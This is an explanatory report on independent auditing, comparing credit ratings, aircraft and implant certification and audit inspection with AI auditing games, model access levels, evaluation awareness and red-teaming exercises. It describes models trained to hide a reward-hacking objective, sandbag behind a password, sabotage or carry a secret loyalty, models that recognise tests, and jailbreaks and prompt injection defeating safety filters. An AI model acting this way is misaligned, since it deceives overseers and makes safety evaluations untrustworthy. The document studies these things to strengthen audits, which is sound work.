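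Later comparisons don't settle whether credit ratings are better when investors pay for them instead of issuers. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) found that Moody's was slower to identify default risk than Rapid Ratings, a firm paid by its subscribers. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay, and found that neither payment model produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. S&P did better than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Investors can also put pressure on a rater. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that participants' ratings leaned towards their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

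Competition between raters may help where changing who pays them doesn't. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, started rating it. A second opinion from a rater paid by someone else acts as a rough check on the first, even when neither rater can prove the other wrong at the time.

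### Two products that passed

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the work on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX this way. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor.

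The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents in that role reported potential undue pressure. The committee also criticised FAA managers for siding with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, so delegation wasn't the only problem.

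The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its outside certifier. PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. The certifier, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, was PIP's notified body and had to assess the company's quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined.

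Purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. Inspectors from the French medical-device regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they visited the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. A 2012 report by the French health authorities described how PIP had hidden the non-medical gel from inspectors.

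The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, unless it had evidence that something was wrong. TÜV could therefore have done what the rules generally required and still missed the fraud. The EU changed those rules in 2017, and notified bodies now have to visit each device manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test product samples.

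### Inspecting the auditors

After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges. Until then, audit firms had largely reviewed each other. The PCAOB registers audit firms, investigates them and can fine them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

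Companies still pay their auditors under the Act, but a board committee, not the managers whose accounts are under audit, must now hire them. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator argued for making companies change auditors regularly, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The PCAOB is thus closer than the Gujarat experiment to a test of back-checks alone, though the Act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to clients.

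Some of the better evidence on inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) comes from abroad. Foreign companies listed in the United States also need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in those countries with auditors in countries that allowed inspections. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The countries weren't assigned at random, so the comparison is weaker than an experiment, but it suggests that the prospect of an inspection makes auditors more careful.

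Regular inspections have not made financial audits reliable. Staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) reported that in about 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support the opinion. The figure was about 39% in 2024. Inspectors mostly pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. Even so, these rates are high for a profession with detailed standards and two decades of inspections.

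### Does any of this carry over to AI?

The Gujarat back-checks worked because the law set a numerical limit and two honest people measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. AI safety often lacks both. Suppose an auditor reports that a chatbot's filter lets through 1% of dangerous requests, and a back-checker using her own prompts finds 4%. The auditor may have lied, or the back-checker may be better at writing prompts. If a regulator fined auditors for every such gap, it would punish honest ones, but if it tolerated fourfold differences, dishonest auditors could underreport without being caught.

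The auditor can save her prompts, the model's answers and the exact version of the model, so that the back-checker can rerun the prompts. That would expose invented results, which were a large part of the problem in Gujarat, but not the deliberate choice of easy prompts. Detecting that requires a fresh test by someone else, and preferably comparisons over many audits, since one bad result could be chance. The Gujarat bonus worked this way, averaging each auditor's errors over nine pollutants before ranking her against the others.

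Averaging suits ordinary automated decisions better than frontier models. Thousands of employers might use hiring software, and two auditors using the same records to count how often it rejects women should get the same answer. There are only a few frontier developers, and the failures that matter most may never have happened. An auditor judging the risk of a catastrophe is more like a credit rater than a pollution auditor, and the evidence on who should pay is most mixed for credit ratings.

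Accountants and factory auditors would reply that an audit doesn't need a number for safety, because much of what they check is whether people did what they were supposed to do. A factory auditor can see whether a fire exit is locked. PCAOB inspectors check whether an auditor had enough evidence for her opinion, without redoing the company's accounts. An AI auditor could likewise establish whether the company ran the tests its own policy promised, whether it ran them on the version it released, and whether anyone changed the results afterwards. A back-checker could go through the same logs and reach the same answers.

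This is a good reply, and it makes much of AI auditing feasible now. But PIP had a certified quality system and still put the wrong gel in its implants. The shift Power described, from checking products to checking control systems, carries this risk. An AI auditor should therefore also test the released model and compare the company's records with sources the company doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's logs.

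Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI auditing, because few organisations can test a frontier model well and it takes time to learn how a developer's systems work. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year, and any of them could measure wastewater. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client takes a lot of effort. In the supply-chain study, however, auditors who returned to the same factory reported fewer violations. A fixed term of several years, with no renewal and with back-checks by a different organisation, seems a sensible compromise, though nobody has tested it on AI companies.

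## Experiments on how much access an AI auditor needs

In Gujarat, researchers could catch a dishonest auditor by sending someone else to measure the same chimney. That doesn't work when an auditor is looking for a hidden goal in a language model, because nobody knows whether there is one to find. Researchers therefore use auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a particular flaw and other teams, who don't know what it is, look for it with whatever access the rules allow. The organisers can then count what the auditors missed. For example, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an AI agent hold hundreds of probing conversations with test models. The agent found 7 of the 10 planted behaviours.

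Samuel Marks and colleagues set the pattern for later auditing games with *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to be a reward hacker, which pursues high scores from the system that grades its answers in training, even at the expense of giving good answers. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. One technique from the 2025 study makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model trained to conceal its objective as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user.

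Three of the four teams succeeded, which is a good result, but they all examined the same model. The game also included no problem-free models, so it did not penalize teams for being too suspicious.

### Sound models that look guilty

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, penalized false accusations in a game about sandbagging. A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a sandbagging model could go on sale with too few. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged.

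The team trained each sandbagger to underperform unless a password appeared in the prompt. With the password, it had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, to show that it still had the ability. The three models that weren't sandbaggers could lose at most 5 points on any test. The rules also let the team mislead the auditors by giving any model odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

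The auditors, also three or four people, first had 160 person-hours. They could read test transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations (the numbers it computes while working on an answer). They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three sound models of sandbagging.

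The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. With these, they found the sandbagger they had missed, but they still judged only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than chance.

Black-box methods mostly worked in a practice round with simpler models. In the main game, the sandbaggers had learned to imitate the actual answers of a weaker model, and neither their transcripts nor extra prompting revealed the sandbagging. The probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them.

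Training was the most useful method. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, every sandbagger showed its full ability. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. That hardly matters for many decisions. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack needs its best score, whatever was holding it back. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use training this way for now. However, the auditor needs a correct answer from the same kind of test, because training on other tests didn't restore the ability.

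### What helped an automated auditor

Human auditing games are slow, and nobody can play the same one again after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They built 56 target models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways, and gave all the models extra training not to confess. Some of the models flattered every user, some invented citations, and some subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests.

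The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus "honesty steering" of the model's activations | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
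| Chat, plus many ready-made openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model continuing raw text | 58.0% |

The three best methods count as black-box because they use only the model's text inputs and outputs. But a chat window isn't enough, because the auditor has to be able to write the first words of the model's answer or remove the formatting that separates the user's words from the model's. The auditor also needs many varied inputs. In the successful versions, a second AI model wrote these and returned all the results. When the auditing agent had to write its own inputs for the same three methods, it did no better than with chat.

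White-box tools were less useful. Honesty steering adds a pattern associated with honest answers to a model's activations, but it often made models produce false confessions of faults. Other tools helped in particular cases. For example, in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, the agent identified a model that criticised proposed AI regulation. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can interpret, and in 15 with ready-made openings, which need no access to activations.

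The way Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour made at least as much difference as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest targets, which had learned it from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. The average was 22.2% on the hardest targets, which had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. On these, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

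Suppose an auditor missed flaws as often as the agent did and never reported a flaw in a sound model. If someone thought a model had a 50% chance of being sound, a clean report from the chat-only auditor should raise that to about 61%. A clean report from the best method in the table would raise it to about 70%.

Other experiments suggest that black-box auditors mostly find what a model writes down. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent audited 163 models with planted biases. Black-box audits succeeded far more often on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. All three white-box methods helped find biases about race, but one, steering, made biases about age harder to find.

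In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared both sound ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a concealed loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Black-box audits missed it unless the auditors knew whom it served, but checks of the training data found the planted examples.

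### The argument for seeing inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued for deeper access before most of these games took place. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. She is likely to miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. She can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it, so she doesn't know which of them stopped a dangerous answer. If she finds a failure, she can learn little about its cause from the outputs, and the company may train the model to handle only her examples.

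An auditor with white-box access can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would move the model towards or away from a harmful answer. She can use them to guide her search for attacks instead of relying on trial and error. Outsiders already use gradients to build attacks on open models, then try those attacks on closed ones. A white-box auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it further) to see whether an ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

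The most ambitious part of the argument concerns interpretability, the study of what a model's internal states represent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor who finds its answers fair has learned only about the conversations she tested. If no classifier she tried could predict from the chatbot's internal states whether a user was conservative or liberal, she would also have some evidence about the conversations she didn't test. That evidence would be weaker than it seems, because a better classifier might succeed.

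Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. This gives auditors clues about where to look. For example, an auditor who knows which tests the company has already run can run different ones.

The games have supported fine-tuning and access to training data more strongly than reading internal states. Fine-tuning restored the ability of every sandbagger in the UK game. Probes and similar tools produced false alarms there, and in AuditBench they were often no better than chat. These results may reflect the limits of today's tools more than those of white-box access itself. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent sometimes drew the wrong conclusion even when it had the right evidence, and they think better agents may narrow that gap. Cen and Alur point out that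 black-box access avoids some of the risks of stronger access, and ask when an audit needs more.

### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels, which combine access to the model with information about it. These are separate from the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

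| Level | Access to the model | Information, for example | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | System prompt, list of safeguards | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal signals, and fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | Test methods, error rates of safety filters | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: all internal states, and full control over fine-tuning | Complete internal test reports, controlled searches of the training data | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

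Under this scheme, the training that exposed the UK sandbaggers would need AL2, and a search of the training data would need AL3. Even black-box access can include things that customers don't get. Charnock and colleagues list a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, the model's unedited reasoning, and the option to turn off the safety filters.

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems, because they don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but companies have sometimes allowed about a week.

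Charnock and colleagues based the levels on published research, expert discussions and the wording of the Code. No experiment has yet compared what the same auditors find at each level, so the levels are better for describing an audit than for predicting how much the auditors will miss.

### Keeping secrets from the auditor

Companies have reasons to limit auditors' access. Someone with deep access might leak the weights, which would let others run the model without its safeguards. Even more limited access can reveal trade secrets, since the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and parts of its design. An auditor who tests the safety filters learns ways around them, and one who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Google made a stronger objection while lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, claiming that there would always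 be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

For most of these risks, researchers have proposed ways to give access without handing over the model:

- Through a structured interface, the auditor sends her analysis to the developer's servers and gets the results back, but never holds a copy of the weights. She could develop her tests on a mock model first.
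- In on-site review, she works in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.
- A secure enclave is a sealed environment in which the auditor's test can run on the company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Current versions need everyone online at the same time, and such tools still have to become more efficient before they can handle large computations reliably.

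Contracts, temporary accounts and rules on conflicts of interest would add protection, as they do in financial auditing. Leaks would still be possible. Some combinations of internal values might let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for companies to challenge particular requests. But they argue that auditors may pose less risk than the companies' own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. That seems right, so secrecy is a poor reason to refuse auditors access, though it does justify controls.

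But those controls could weaken the audit. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping a log of everything an evaluator does on the company's servers. The log discourages theft, but it also lets a dishonest company see exactly what the evaluator tested and prepare for the next visit. An independent body could hold the logs and open them only after a suspected leak.

### When the model recognises the test

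Evaluation awareness can mislead an auditor even when the company is honest. A model that recognises a test might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nobody can get hurt in a simulation.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mix of 413 test transcripts and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

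The real conversations behind these scores came from public collections, which may not resemble the traffic a company sees. All of the models rated conversations written by Claude models as more realistic, so they may have been responding partly to writing style. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, so the scores don't show whether a model would notice a test unprompted or act on it.

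Testers usually measure unprompted awareness by counting how often a model mentions, in its reasoning or its answer, that it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures this separately from whether a model can recognise a test when asked. Frequent mentions can make a test's results unreliable. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, including scenarios about blackmail and attempted murder, because the model had often remarked that it was being tested. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company as saying that it didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour. An outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on another frontier model's alignment for the same reason, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

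But a model that rarely mentions being tested may still recognise tests. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor did, yet Anthropic, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, said further analysis suggested that the model could often recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also found that linear probes could tell test prompts from real ones using the activations of all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

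This matters most for an auditor who sees only the finished model. If she runs 300 tests without a failure, the usual 1% bound on the failure rate covers only situations that look like tests to the model. Better behaviour late in training is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues note that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. An auditor could check whether the model's behaviour improved only as it got better at recognising tests if she had copies saved during training, but not with the final version alone.

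White-box access allows a more direct check. An auditor can suppress the internal pattern associated with being tested, then run the test again. If the model behaves worse, the first result overstated how well it behaves. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing such patterns altered safety-related behaviour, but the method is still crude. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examined a model that produces a marker when a prompt looks like a test. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the situation was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, while changing the model's activations worked less well. Any black-box auditor can add such a line, although a more capable model might still treat the prompt as a test.

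In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly warns that seeing no failures in its own tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Planted flaws and real ones

Evaluation awareness is also a reason to interpret results from auditing games cautiously. A planted flaw usually appears whenever its trigger does, but a real flaw might appear only when the model detects no signs of testing.

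Planted flaws may be easier to find for other reasons too. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that brief training on one behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas a flaw that develops over months of ordinary training could be more diffuse. Their agent also knew that every model had a flaw to find. Finally, one training example may be enough to reveal the hidden ability of a password-locked model, but not that of a model that underperforms for its own reasons.

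Other differences make the games harder than real audits. The UK team trained its sandbaggers specifically to fool the auditors, as a malicious developer might. A model that began sandbagging without its developer intending it might discuss its plan in its written reasoning, where a monitor could read it. Taylor and colleagues expect that basic monitoring would probably catch today's models doing this.

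The miss rates therefore don't carry over to real models. The UK results come from ten models and one team of auditors, too few to give reliable rates even within the game. In AuditBench, average success more than halved when only the training method changed, and nobody knows which method, if any, produces flaws like those in a frontier model. The comparisons between tools are more useful, but a tool that worked on only one kind of planted flaw could easily fail on a real one.

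## Red-teaming exercises: what they tested and what they found

Unlike the players of an auditing game, a red team attacks a real system, and nobody has a full list of the system's flaws to show what the team missed. A clean result therefore means little without the details of the exercise, and AI companies have used "red-teaming" for very different exercises.

### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red-teaming to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s by having independent evaluators attack classified systems as an intruder would. Later teams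 also tried to trick staff and get past locked doors.

Those teams had a particular enemy in mind and attacked the whole organisation. AI red-teaming often does neither, because much of it consists of people typing prompts into a chatbot until it produces something offensive or false. Sven Cattell founded the AI Village at the hacker conference DEF CON. In a talk abstract reprinted in the newsletter tl;dr sec, he complains that bias tests and attempts to stop models saying bad things aren't really red-teaming, because they have no adversary. His criticism includes an event he organised himself. He is right about the history, but a chatbot that gives false legal advice to someone who asks an honest question still needs testing, whatever the test is called.

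### Six exercises and no blocked release

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined 104 research papers and six exercises found through public reports and news stories. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at a public event at DEF CON. All six found harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

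Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the companies had fixed the problems testers found, because the companies said so little about any fixes.

The choice of testers affected the findings. According to two of the reports, testing before release lasted six or seven months. Crowdworkers and conference visitors got roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, and they tended to stay with subjects where they could get a bad answer quickly. Harder attacks may have gone untested. Companies published examples of harmful behaviour in only half the cases, though one released a full set of 38,961 attacks. Nobody published the total cost, which an outside group would need to plan its own exercise.

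The research papers had a similar bias. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms that nobody defends, such as leaking private data. Developers mostly took little public action on the attacks that researchers reported. OpenAI changed ChatGPT after researchers got it to reveal training data, but only once the researchers had published their findings, 90 days after first telling the company.

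Feffer and colleagues use "security theater" to describe offering red-teaming as the answer to every safety concern. They object because a company can then say that it red-teamed a model without saying what it found or fixed. They accept that companies may red-team effectively in private. Even firms with red-teaming experience asked the US standards agency for clearer guidance.

The survey has a gap, since a company that cancelled a model after red-teaming probably wouldn't have announced it. The cases are also old by the standards of AI. Neither limitation affects the complaint about reporting, because readers can only judge an exercise by what the company publishes.

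### The model and everything around it

Majumdar and colleagues say that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in models and neglect the software, people and decisions around them. They want red-teaming to begin before anyone builds a system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and to continue until the system is retired. For a welfare agency's fraud software, this would mean asking whether the model flags the right people and also how caseworkers will treat a flag.

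At its broadest, this proposal makes red-teaming hard to distinguish from ordinary risk management. Microsoft's experience gives good support to the narrower complaint, that testing a model alone misses weaknesses in the system around it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by the company's own red team up to October 2024. Simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and the most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of a system. In one video application, testing the model alone would have missed an outdated component, unrelated to the model, that could have given an attacker access to internal resources.

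Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, which compares models by asking them the same questions. A benchmark covers harms that somebody has already defined, while a red team can look for new ones. Microsoft's team does this partly by imitating users who mean no harm. For example, it asked an image generator for a secretary and a boss, without specifying their sex, and had people label the results of 50 attempts per prompt. It also played the role of someone in distress in conversations with a chatbot. Software helps the team try more variations, but the team still needs specialists to judge answers about medicine or weapons.

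The last of Microsoft's eight lessons is that the work is never complete. Its red team aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain, through repeated rounds of attack and repair. That aim is sensible and easier to test than a claim that a system is safe. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues work for Microsoft, describe five cases in detail, and don't say how often a finding delayed or stopped a launch. The red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. The paper is therefore much better evidence about how AI products fail than about whether red-teaming changes what Microsoft releases.

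### Fifty minutes at DEF CON

The public event at DEF CON in August 2023 was the largest of its kind at the time. According to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested language models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies over two and a half days. Each had 50 minutes to attempt as many of 21 tasks as they could, such as getting a model to do a sum wrong, invent a place or reveal a hidden credit card number. If everyone used one full session, they spent a total of about 1,870 hours. The three highest scorers won graphics processors worth about $4,500 each.

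The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show that judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%, although the slides give the rate as 45.39%. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports success rates of 76% for faulty maths, 61% for invented geography and 45% for false legal information.

Participants submitted a conversation only when they thought they had succeeded, so these percentages measure how often the judges agreed with them, not how often chatbots fail. Judges accepted about one submission for every six or seven conversations, but that ratio depends on which tasks people chose. The credit card task attracted 2,350 conversations, while the task about models that treat groups inconsistently because they overcorrect for a minority attracted only 191.

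One task was to make a model say that some people are less valuable than others. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a participant who got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions. The expert judges disagreed about whether the model had failed.

The companies had considerable influence over the event. They helped design the tasks, and the models were anonymous. Some models had little safety training, while others had extra layers of protection, so a reader can't tell whose safeguards failed or whether customers used the version that failed. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the final report, whose authors included people from Cohere and Google. The partner companies saw the report before publication, though the authors say they did their analysis independently.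 Cattell told CyberScoop that the agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like".

The report is still useful for its finding that successful manipulation often looked like ordinary conversation, so people may lead a chatbot into a false answer by accident. The organisers also wanted to expand the group of people who know how to evaluate language models, according to Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury's *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*. The event was better suited to that purpose than to certifying models.

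The 2024 DEF CON event was smaller, with nearly 500 participants. They attacked a named open model, OLMo, protected by a named safety filter, according to a winner's account published by CSET, *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) contrasts this event with the 2023 one, where participants looked for one-off prompts. In 2024, they had to show statistically that the model departed from its own documentation.

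That improved the test but exposed another problem. Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* quotes Cattell as saying that "public red teaming an AI model is not possible" because the documentation of what models are meant to do is fragmented and inadequate. According to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025), the organisers want a shared system for recording AI flaws, like the public catalogue that security researchers use for ordinary software.

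### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

The easiest way to test a safeguard is to run a list of known attack prompts and count how many succeed, but the defender can prepare for the list. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards, and against malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a separate contest with a $20,000 prize fund, more than 500 people collectively beat every defence they faced.

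Persistence alone accounts for some of the difference. Suppose each attempt has a 3% chance of getting past a filter. A test with one attempt per question would show about 97% of attempts blocked, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker would also learn from the failures, which would raise the chance further.

Some products may be stronger than these results suggest, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested defences one at a time, whereas a company can combine several and suspend an account that keeps setting off warnings. Fixed lists are still useful because they are cheap and repeatable and can show whether an update has made a model worse, but they go out of date. In the safety documentation for its web-browsing agent, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI says it plans to stop publishing results for an older test set and use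 a harder one that gives a more useful signal.

### Paying people to break a safeguard

A bounty hunter earns money only by finding a failure in the system, unlike an auditor whom the company hires.

Anthropic used a bounty to test filters it calls constitutional classifiers, which check what users send to a model and what the model writes back. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The company reported the first round in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

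This test was much more demanding than the one at DEF CON, but it used a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so customers never used it in that form. The test would also have counted a participant as failing if they got a detailed answer to only one question, though a real attacker might need only one.

Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. In February 2025 it put a demonstration online for a week and asked the public to get through eight levels of questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

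The estimated effort was similar in both rounds, but the outcomes were very different. Both the system and the participants had changed, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more. It does show that 3,000 hours of failed attacks are little guarantee that the next 3,700 will fail too. The first round averaged about 16 hours for each of its 183 participants, many of whom probably tried the same things, whereas one attacker who spent 1,000 hours could build on everything she learned.

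In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its updated classifiers, and moved the programme to Claude Opus 4 after releasing that model. In January 2026 it reported the results of more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming on a newer design that needed less computation. No attack had got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. A month later, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), described an automated attack that could produce universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. Developing the attack set off many warnings, so a company that looks for patterns across requests might still catch the attacker.

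### Government testers and released agents

ChatGPT Agent is an AI system that can act for its user, for example by browsing websites and filling in forms. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested it in 2025, first with early access and then after its release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) says that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The complete attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

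CAISI's team at first thought the two vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. After more analysis, the team combined them with an attack on the AI model itself and found that an attacker could use them. Testers with less time could easily have reported that the system passed.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The institute repeatedly attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened them after each round. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings,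 which would probably have led to a ban if OpenAI had not switched off bans for the test.

These exercises are among the most useful on record because skilled outsiders attacked real systems and then attacked the fixes. But the detailed account comes from OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute and NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, confirmed the work and referred readers to the companies' own posts. OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part, how many hours they spent or what result would have led it to postpone a launch.

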